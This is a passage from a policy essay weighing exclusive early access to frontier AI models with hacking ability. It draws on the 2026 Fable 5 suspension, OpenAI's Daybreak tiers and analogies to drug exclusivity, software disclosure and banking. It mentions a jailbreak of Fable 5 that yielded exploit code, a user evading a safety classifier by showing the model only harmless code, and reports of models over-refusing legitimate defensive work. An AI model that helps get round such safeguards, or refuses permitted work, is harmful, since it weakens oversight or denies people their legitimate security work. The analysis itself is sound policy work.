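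In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe worries more about inventions that never happen. He points out that graduate students and professors did the foundational work on fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program unexpected inputs, and he expects the best defensive uses of AI to come from an equally varied group. A programme limited to large companies leaves most of those people out. The argument is plausible, but nobody can count the tools that researchers didn't build, and Saxe supports it with history rather than data on AI.

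Outside safety researchers are a special case because their work makes the eventual release safer. RUSI notes that the European Union's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and that some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have. It also argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. If a developer keeps them out until the public release, everyone else waits just as long, but the delay does less to improve safety. Giving them early access has no downside for the public unless their findings delay the release.

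### The June 2026 withdrawal

Project Glasswing withheld a model that the public had never had. In June 2026 a government order took one away.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

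At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the order to bar foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

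Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but many security specialists agreed that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led a group that asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. When SC Media reported on the letter, 126 people had signed it, including at least 26 current or former heads of security. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if the process was transparent and set out in law.

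On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious use of the models and to work with the government on future releases. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

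#### What people lost

The documented loss is 19 days without the two models, plus a lasting reduction in what Fable 5 will do. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests are sent to the weaker Opus 4.8. In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (O'Connor, 2026), two security practitioners who had used the model for weeks say this happened even with trivial questions that had a hint of security in them, and with some that had none. One of them got around it by splitting his code into separate folders and showing the model only the harmless parts. This kind of restriction has no end date, and in the formula it reduces g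 instead of adding to m.

Business leaders described much larger losses but gave no figures. In NDTV's report, the head of an Indian security company called the shutdown "an operational shock", and another executive warned that losing a model can disrupt entire business processes. That is true in general, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few companies could have rebuilt important operations around it, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. The executives' warnings are therefore more convincing when applied to future shutdowns.

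A rough calculation also suggests a modest loss for consumers. About 19 per cent of the AI users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed used Claude, which implies nearly 22 million users in the United States. If all of them had switched to Fable 5 and gained $13.25 a month from it, 19 days without it cost them about $180 million. If a tenth had switched, the loss was about $18 million. These sums exclude businesses and foreign users, who may have lost more.

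Defenders had a stronger claim to have lost something important. O'Connor thinks the order probably hurt them more than attackers, who had already combined older models into capable systems and didn't need a supervised one. But he also argues that a good set of tools built around an older model could already do most of the work. The open letter has the same problem. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi could find the same flaws, the order did little to protect the public, but defenders could also have used those models. Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur quoted in SC Media, called the letter's statements contradictory and noted that most defenders lacked access to Mythos's hacking abilities anyway. The best argument against the order is therefore that it achieved very little, not that it left defenders helpless.

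The suspension was a reasonable precaution if the expected damage it prevented exceeded the loss to consumers. For an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, the suspension had to lower the chance of attack by about 0.2 percentage points to justify a consumer loss of $18 million, or 1.8 points to justify a loss of $180 million. An official who had only Amazon's report on the evening of 12 June might have believed the reduction was that large. Anthropic's tests suggest it was close to zero, and officials could have asked for such tests before sending the letter.

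The effect on foreign customers' trust may outlast all of this. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of Accenture, says in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously before. RUSI expects such episodes to strengthen the push for home-grown models in Europe and for open-weight ones elsewhere. If companies choose a worse model because they fear losing a better one, the order will keep harming them long after it has ended. There is little evidence so far of how many companies will do this. Birchall cites a survey in which 46 per cent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work at home, but 43 per cent said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty.

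### Whether early users pull ahead

The loss from delay may continue after everyone has the model. Suppose two equally large firms grow by 1 per cent a month without a new model and 2 per cent with it. If one gets the model six months earlier, it is about 6 per cent larger by the time the other gets it. Both then grow at the same rate, so the late firm stays about 6 per cent behind if nothing else changes. The formula counts the growth the late firm missed during the six months but not the gap in the years that follow.

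This is the fear behind the question about JPMorganChase, and there is some evidence that experience with AI is beneficial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequent users typically valued their tools at $36.90 a month more than infrequent users did. Practice may have made the tools more useful to them, but people who need AI more will also use it more often.

Firms that start later also benefit from the delay. They get a better and cheaper model than the first users did, as Glasswing's latecomers found when Anthropic cut its prices, and they can copy methods that earlier users had to work out. In security, an early user's repairs also protect later users that run the same software. But when firms compete for customers and market share, one firm's gain is another's loss. The disadvantage of exclusion is therefore more likely to compound when the chosen partners use a model to improve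 their products than when they use it only to repair software. Anthropic limited Glasswing partners to defensive work, which is a good reason to doubt that a few months of exclusion did lasting commercial harm.

### Weighing delay against catastrophe

Some economists and philosophers ask how much risk of catastrophe humanity should accept to get the benefits of powerful AI sooner. Their answers differ enormously, mostly because they rest on a few different assumptions.

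In his 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones sets out a simple version of this trade-off. He assumes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10 per cent richer but carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction, and that society chooses when to stop. A year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption, so the 1 per cent risk is equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society goes ahead. As people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

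How long society should continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If doubling people's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable. The decision depends just as much on the yearly risk. If that is above about 1.7 per cent, society should not start at all under either assumption.

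Jones also finds that people should accept far more risk if AI would lengthen their lives. People who are already comfortable gain little from extra consumption, but extra years of life can offset the years they might lose in a catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on that point in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people who are alive now, and assumes that an AI far more capable than humans could cure ageing. An average person has about 40 years left, but could expect about 1,400 with the death rate of a healthy young adult. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, which is more than 40. By this measure, people should accept a risk of death of up to 97 per cent if the only alternative is never to build such an AI.

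Waiting is usually a third option, and it changes the result. In a simplified example with invented figures, the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent, safety research lowers it at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and 1 per cent of people die each year before they can benefit. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by about two percentage points, which outweighs the lives lost to delay. The yearly gain and loss become equal after roughly eight years, when the risk has fallen to about 9 per cent. If safety research lowers the risk at a rate of only 4 per cent a year, no wait is worthwhile. But if future generations count as well, a year's delay loses a far smaller share of everything at stake. If that share is 0.1 per cent and research lowers the risk at the original rate, the best wait is about 30 years.

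Readers who think that an early death is no worse than a person never being born, or who doubt that AI will cure ageing, will reject Bostrom's 97 per cent figure. His paper explicitly leaves out future people. The assumption about the pace of safety research is harder to settle, because nobody has measured how quickly that research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Neither argument applies directly to withholding a single model for three months. Jones and Bostrom consider when the most powerful AI arrives, and a developer can use a model it withholds to build the next one. The cures and dangers may therefore come as soon as they would have if the developer had released the model, or sooner. Withholding the model delays medical advances only if outside scientists would have made those advances with it, or if the developer needed the lost sales to fund its research.

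For many of the cases he examines, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn more about a system's dangers once they have the system to study. This supports a period of exclusive access only if the developer spends it on that study rather than moving on to the next model. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

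## Evidence from medicines, software flaws and banking

Governments and researchers used protected periods to influence companies long before frontier AI existed, and economists have measured some of the results. American drug law comes closest to rewarding safety work with exclusivity.

### Medicines: six months in return for tests

Companies usually test a new drug on adults. Historically, only about a quarter of approved drugs sold in the United States had enough data on children for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve instructions on dose, safety or effectiveness. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to provide the missing data, but few did. In 1997 Congress offered a reward. A company that completes the studies of children that the FDA requests gets six more months before other manufacturers can sell cheap generic copies.

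The FDA specifies the number, size and design of the trials. If the company declines to run them, it gets no extension, and the FDA can ask for a grant-funded study instead, according to PharmExec's *Kid Tested Government Approved*. Offering the extension worked much better than encouragement had. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports that the offer had led to more than 300 studies and 148 drug label changes by May 2008. About half of the studies tested whether a drug worked, a third examined how children's bodies process it, and a fifth examined safety.

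In 2007 Li, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated what companies spent and earned in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*. They took nine of the 59 drugs companies submitted between 2002 and 2004, one from each area of medicine. They based trial costs on the companies' final reports, and the value of the extra months, after production costs and tax, on sales records. The table shows six of the nine, in millions of dollars.

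| Condition studied | Cost of trials | Net return from six months | Net return if the extension were three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 7 | 508 | 251 |
| Depression and anxiety | 35 | 242 | 104 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6 | 134 | 64 |
| Attention deficit disorder | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| High blood pressure | 10 | 41 | 15 |
| Bacterial infection | 13 | -9 | -11 |

Eight of the nine drugs would have made money even with a three-month extension. But five of the nine had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of the full 59, so the sample makes the programme look more generous than it usually was. A more typical drug might have annual sales of $181 million, which the paper gives as the median for all 59, and the nine drugs' median trial cost. If its extension begins in 3.4 years, Li and colleagues' method gives a net return of about $12 million from six months but less than $1 million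 from three. (The paper's breakdown by sales implies a higher median, which would make three months somewhat more profitable.) A shorter extension would therefore save the public money on the best-selling drugs, but companies might not test the less profitable ones.

Later studies also found high average returns. Sinha and colleagues (2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. The 141 trials enrolled 20,240 children and cost $4.9 billion, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. For 31 of the drugs, at least one study showed safety and effectiveness in children. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* gives their median cost as $36.4 million and their median net return as $176 million. RAPS calls the $36.4 million a cost per trial, but it fits the $4.9 billion total only as a cost per drug.

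*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that four cancer drugs brought in $1.24 billion from the extension, while their trials cost $156 million. Ruxolitinib accounted for $741 million of that revenue and eribulin for $42 million, barely more than the average cost of a drug's trials. The reward depends on sales, not on how much testing a product needs or how much harm the tests might prevent. An AI equivalent would pay more for a popular chatbot than for a specialised biology model that needed more testing.

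Only one of the four cancer drugs won approval for use in children, but all four earned the extension, because companies get it whatever the trials find. The European Union's six-month extension works the same way, according to *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use*. A company can therefore find that its drug is unsafe or ineffective in children without losing the extension. Studies under the American programme supplied most of the data that led FDA advisers to recommend a warning about suicidal thinking in children who take certain antidepressants. The depression drug in Li and colleagues' sample got such a warning, and the trials did not show that it worked in children, yet the extension still earned its maker an estimated $242 million. If the extension had required a favourable result, the company would have had a strong reason to design a trial that made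 the drug look good.

The programme is less good at getting tests done early. The FDA granted the extension for the four cancer drugs 11 to 13 years after first approving them. The extra months come at the end of a drug's existing protection, so a company gains little by finishing sooner. An AI developer under a similar rule might deliver its results after a better model had replaced the one it tested.

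Patients and insurers pay for the extension through higher prices. One study in the review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* estimated that six more months of exclusivity for three classes of drugs cost Utah's public insurance programme $2.2 million over 18 months, or about $430 million when projected nationwide. Sinha and colleagues suggested that policymakers consider paying for the trials directly. Companies typically earn several times what their trials cost, so direct payment looks cheaper, provided companies cooperate.

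### Tests that use up the protected time

The extension adds months to a patent that has already run for years during earlier testing. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before they begin trials. If the trials take three years, about 17 years of protection remain when sales begin, compared with about two if they take 18. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) tested whether companies avoid drugs that need long trials.

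The study looked at cancer because a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. The longer patients live without the drug, the longer the trial takes. A company funded a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, where five-year survival is about 10 per cent, but only about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where it is about 70 per cent. Only 523 trials were for cancer prevention. Across the 201 combinations, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9 per cent fewer trials.

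Early cancers might have fewer trials because there are fewer promising ideas for treating them. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA often accepts blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so companies do not have to wait to see how long patients live. These cancers had about twice as many trials as others with similar survival rates, and the number did not fall as survival rose. That makes a shortage of ideas a less likely explanation, although blood cancers differ from other cancers in many ways.

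Society also prefers quick results, all else being equal, so favouring short trials is not in itself a mistake. But private funders favoured them more strongly than public funders did. When survival was 10 points higher, there were about 9 per cent fewer public trials, and the number of private trials fell by roughly a further 4 per cent. Public money paid for essentially all of the approximately 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years.

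Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays before drugs go on sale. They cannot tell how much of the bias against drugs with long delays comes from patents and how much from managers who care too little about distant profits. Starting a drug's patent when it goes on sale would correct only the part that comes from patents.

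The evidence from medicines is some of the best for the view that short exclusivity discourages slow safety work. If a developer has a seven-month lead, a one-month test uses up a seventh of it and a six-month test uses up most of it, so the developer has good reason to choose quick tests. But drug companies can't sell a drug until they complete its trials, so they drop drugs that would take too long to test. An AI developer may instead drop the slow test and sell the model anyway.

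The cancer results also suggest remedies other than longer exclusivity. Public funders could pay for the slow tests, or researchers could find quick measures that reliably predict later harm. Blood counts were useful because doctors agreed that they closely tracked survival. AI developers have many quick tests, but no comparable record connects a model's scores with the harm it later does.

### Software flaws: protection with a deadline

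In software security, the protected period is how long a researcher keeps a flaw secret after reporting it to the company that makes the software, often 90 days. When it runs out, the researcher publishes, even if the company has no patch ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known limit after it started in 2014. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Since 2021, if the company patches the flaw on time, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch first.

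Disclosing a software flaw immediately would help attackers, but keeping it secret permanently would let the software maker delay the fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets the disclosure deadline and a software maker who decides when to release a patch. The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so it usually patches later than would be best for society. The planner can get it to patch sooner by shortening the time before disclosure.

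A simplified example with invented figures shows why the best deadline for publishing a software flaw falls somewhere between immediately and never. Patching a flaw in t weeks costs the maker 100/t, because faster work is more expensive. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, users lose 1 a week to attackers who find it on their own. After publication, users lose 9 a week until the patch arrives. The maker bears a quarter of these losses.

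| Deadline | Week in which the maker patches | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 6.7 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 5 weeks | 6.7 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 weeks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 weeks | 15 | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 |
| No publication | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

With a deadline of 10 or 15 weeks, the maker finishes just in time. With five weeks, it can't justify the cost of finishing before publication, and attackers have more than a week and a half to exploit a public, unpatched flaw. The example suggests that a planner who doesn't know how long a repair should take should err on the long side, because a deadline that is five weeks too long does much less harm than one that is five weeks too short.

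Arora and colleagues also find that more time does not always produce a better patch. The best deadline is shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the faulty feature.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a software update as a form of disclosure, since it reveals that there was a flaw to repair. It concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if hackers can easily search for unknown flaws. AI makes that search easier, which in this model may strengthen the case for disclosing flaws instead of relying on secrecy.

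Evidence from real patches supports the idea that publishing a flaw speeds up its repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish before a patch exists, so differences between the flaws may explain part of the increase.

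Project Zero's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw that year missed both Project Zero's deadline and a 14-day grace period. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the deadline. Companies may also take a report from Google more seriously than one from an unknown researcher. Mosk's typical repair time of about 110 days came from the Zero Day Initiative, which allows 120 days. The two programmes handle different flaws, but the figures are consistent with companies using much of the time they are given.

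Drug companies ran more tests when they were offered extra months of exclusivity, but software makers patch flaws faster when they have less time before the flaws are made public. The results differ because a drug company gets its extra months only after finishing the tests, while a software maker gets secrecy from the day it receives the report. An AI developer with exclusive access to its model and no obligation to test it is closer to a software maker without a deadline, so giving it more time may just delay the testing.

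### Banking: a licence worth protecting

A bank needs a charter, which is a licence to operate. Many American states once restricted where banks could open branches and kept out banks from other states, so existing banks faced little competition and their charters were valuable. States loosened these limits during the 1970s and 1980s, when many more banks also began to fail.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that the two developments were connected. Because the government insures deposits, depositors have little reason to leave when a bank takes risks. The bank's owners keep the profit if the risks pay off, and the insurer covers much of the loss if they don't. Keeley proposed that banks had nonetheless been cautious because a failed bank loses its charter. Competition weakened this "more to lose" effect by making charters less valuable.

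To test this, Keeley followed large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He estimated the value of each charter by comparing the market value of the company's assets with their value in its accounts. This measure fell when states let in more competitors. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do. They also paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit. Because insurance did not fully cover these deposits, the lower rates suggest that investors considered the banks safer.

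The result for capital is weaker than it looks. A high share price raises both Keeley's measure of charter value and his measure of capital, so the two would tend to move together even if charters had no effect on caution. Good management may also make banks both safer and more valuable. The interest rates are better evidence because they reflect how risky lenders thought the banks were.

Later research generally supports Keeley, with important exceptions. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) also found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital and took less risk with their assets. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) compared local banks that faced different amounts of new competition when their state opened to outside banks, because potential entrants were closer to some than to others. Stronger competition reduced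 profits and charter values and increased risk. This comparison better addresses the possibility that good management explains both valuable charters and low risk.

Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), however, found in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* that banks' loan losses fell after states let them open branches statewide. Efficient banks could then take business from inefficient ones that protection had kept open. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) point out in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that a bank with little competition can charge borrowers more, and that borrowers who owe more interest may take greater risks. Protection from competition can therefore make a bank's loans riskier even while making its owners more careful.

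Profit can also finance risk. *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2020) starts from the fact that some banks with very valuable franchises lost heavily on new financial instruments in the 2008 crisis. In its model, a profitable core business lets a bank borrow more and put the money into risky side activities. An AI developer could similarly use the income from a well-tested model to speed up work on a successor it understands less well.

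An American bank could also expect its charter to protect its profits for decades, whereas a leading AI model typically stays on top for about seven weeks. A few extra months of exclusivity would give a developer far less to protect, so the banking studies support at most a small effect from such an extension. They also suggest that removing protection could be dangerous, because the banks that lost it took more risk.

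### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

The paediatric programme works because the FDA, rather than the company, decides what counts as a test. It writes the request before the trials begin and examines the results before it grants the extension. Bodies such as AISI, CAISI and METR have the skill to do part of this for AI, but developers mostly decide what access they get and, as with METR's review of Anthropic, how much of the evidence the public sees. Under the European code, testers should have 20 business days, but the code does not specify what they should find out. If a government granted extra exclusivity for time spent testing, a developer could earn it by spending 20 days on easy questions.

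AI tests are also harder to specify in advance. The FDA can ask whether a particular dose lowers blood pressure in children aged six to 16, while someone evaluating an AI model may not know which dangerous behaviour to look for. Verification therefore seems feasible for known dangers, such as help with hacking, but much less so for behaviour nobody has seen before.

A disclosure deadline works only if the company can fix the problem. AI companies can fix some problems, such as the software and configuration errors that OpenAI corrected during its September pause. A model's behaviour is harder to fix. A 90-day deadline could make a developer patch its servers, but it could not ensure that anyone knows how to keep a model like GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope.

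AI developers have one advantage over software makers when a model runs on their own servers, because a new safeguard reaches every user at once without anyone installing anything. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

Deadlines also depend on outsiders who can find flaws and threaten to publish them. Independent researchers can examine software that is on sale, but not a model that only its developer uses. Longer exclusive access therefore removes some of the pressure that makes software companies fix their products, unless the developer lets outsiders test the model and publish what they find.

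Keeley's result depends on banks standing to lose their charters if they fail, and AI developers meet this condition least. Like an insured bank, a developer can leave others to bear much of the damage from the risks it takes. But when a bank fails, regulators can close or sell it and leave the shareholders with nothing. After the incidents of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic permanently lost the right to train or sell models. Short pauses and the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 were much smaller penalties than losing a charter.

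Even in banking the threat is not always credible. Governments rescued several large banks in 2008 because they feared the effects of letting the banks fail. A government that relied on a developer's models to defend its own networks would find it similarly hard to shut that developer down.

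## Access regimes and proposals, judged by the evidence

Frontier developers have mostly set the terms of exclusive access themselves, starting in 2019 with a model that now looks harmless. In other fields, drug regulators, bank supervisors and researchers who report software flaws can all set terms that a company has to accept.

### GPT-2, the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any passage in a plausible style, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

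After each release, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse before deciding whether to release the next version, rather than setting dates in advance. A few outside research groups studied the larger versions before their public release. Some tested how credible readers found the text, and others how easily extremists could adapt the model. By November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, and it had a detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95 per cent of the time.

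OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2 in late August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. For the last two months before OpenAI's own release, anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could download the copy. No wave of misuse followed, so we can't conclude from GPT-2 that staging prevented harm, but the case does show that a developer can learn from each stage if it arranges for people to study the model.

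Each step was also irreversible, because people could keep the weights they had downloaded. In 2026 the leading developers run their strongest models on their own servers, so they can give a hospital's security team abilities that they refuse to the public, and can later withdraw that access.

### OpenAI's tiers for defenders

In December 2025 OpenAI planned to let only known groups use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. By April 2026 the resulting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, included thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, to users in the highest tiers.

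A week earlier, Anthropic had opened Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that automated checks on users would let it admit more defenders. Unlike Glasswing, its scheme was open to individuals.

In August OpenAI created two tiers within Daybreak, its security programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders. Blue users get the general models, with safeguards adapted to tasks such as finding flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red users get models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, including building and testing exploits. Both tiers require proof of identity, monitoring and a legal declaration, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber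 breaches*.

The two tiers, Blue and Red, differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI tested them on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. Business Standard reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its public safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent through Red. The test left out much of the ordinary defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so the 2 per cent figure may understate Blue's usefulness. But defenders sometimes have to build an exploit to prove a flaw is real, and Blue gives almost no help with that.

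Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that refusals frustrated many defenders, whichever company's model they used. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, which refused to help, and then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers similarly complain that Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

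A victim can't wait for a company to vet it during an attack, so vetting has to happen beforehand. Getting vetted in advance is easier for a bank with a compliance department than for a small charity. To try to reduce this difference, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that provide essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

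### Releasing a model but holding back one ability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public much sooner than Astra's full hacking abilities. The model met the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the launch for some weeks, then began a broad release on 3 September with strong safeguards against hacking.

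Only a small group of testers got the full abilities. Forlini reports that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", meaning it helped defenders while limiting misuse. OpenAI gave no date for this and no measure outsiders could use to check whether Astra was ready.

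On 5 November OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding and exploiting flaws. Selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and OpenAI planned to give all approved Red customers access over the following weeks, according to International Business Times. GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so the public model would lag behind it even without safeguards.

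OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA puts the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 a flaw. That supports the view that well-funded defenders can find many flaws quickly. Reports differ on how much had been fixed. International Business Times says OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, while The Vanguard USA reports that the owners had patched everything. The difference matters because a proposed patch protects nobody until users install it. Most of these figures come from OpenAI.

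Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it gave the model to partners in its Fairwind programme without setting a date for public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google runs background checks on the organisations that apply. Under the conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may give access only to their own security staff, must track those employees' use and may not resell access.

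Google kept testing Argon and opened it to developers and paying subscribers about two weeks later, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Free users still had to wait. Google also planned to admit hundreds of new Fairwind partners and give them a version with specialised security abilities, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

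Two weeks of early access is enough time to scan software but too short for most repairs, since Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to publish a fix. But Fairwind partners can keep an advantage after the public release because only they have the specialised version, so the two-week window matters less than how long that version stays ahead of what attackers can use.

Holding back only one ability greatly reduces the harm from delay described earlier. A programmer or an accountant gets the model after a few days or weeks, while the restriction on hacking can continue for months. Defenders outside the programmes are harmed more, because safeguards also block some of their legitimate work.

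This approach fails if attackers can get round the safeguards. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of inappropriate hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forlini, but about one in 12 still got through. Monitoring may catch a user who keeps trying, but a developer's own tests can miss weaknesses, as they did with Fable 5, where a way round the safeguards was quickly found in June.

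### The government's preview

Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers that take part give the federal government access to certain models before other trusted partners. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then gets access to these models for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release them to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

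The order places the 30 days before the partners' access, although some accounts describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no minimum or maximum for how long partners have access before the public does, so a developer could comply and release the model publicly one day or one year after its partners get it.

The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some people in the industry wanted 14. The evidence on testing times favours 30 days over either 14 or 90. Thirty days include about 21 business days, just above the European code's 20, while 14 days include only ten.

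The draft's 90 days would have been hard to fit into the pace of development. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Officials could still have been examining one model when the developer was ready to release the next. Even 30 days takes up about three-fifths of the gap.

The order does not specify what officials must do during the preview, or what happens if they find something dangerous. Its test covers only hacking, so it would not catch a model that was dangerous in biology. A government preview also takes time away from other defenders. If attackers will get an equal model six months after the developer finishes its own, a one-month preview leaves those defenders at most five months.

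The order also deals with repair, which the Glasswing evidence suggests is often the harder task. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would check newly found flaws, decide which were most urgent and coordinate patches. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A programme for large software companies is most likely to miss organisations like these.

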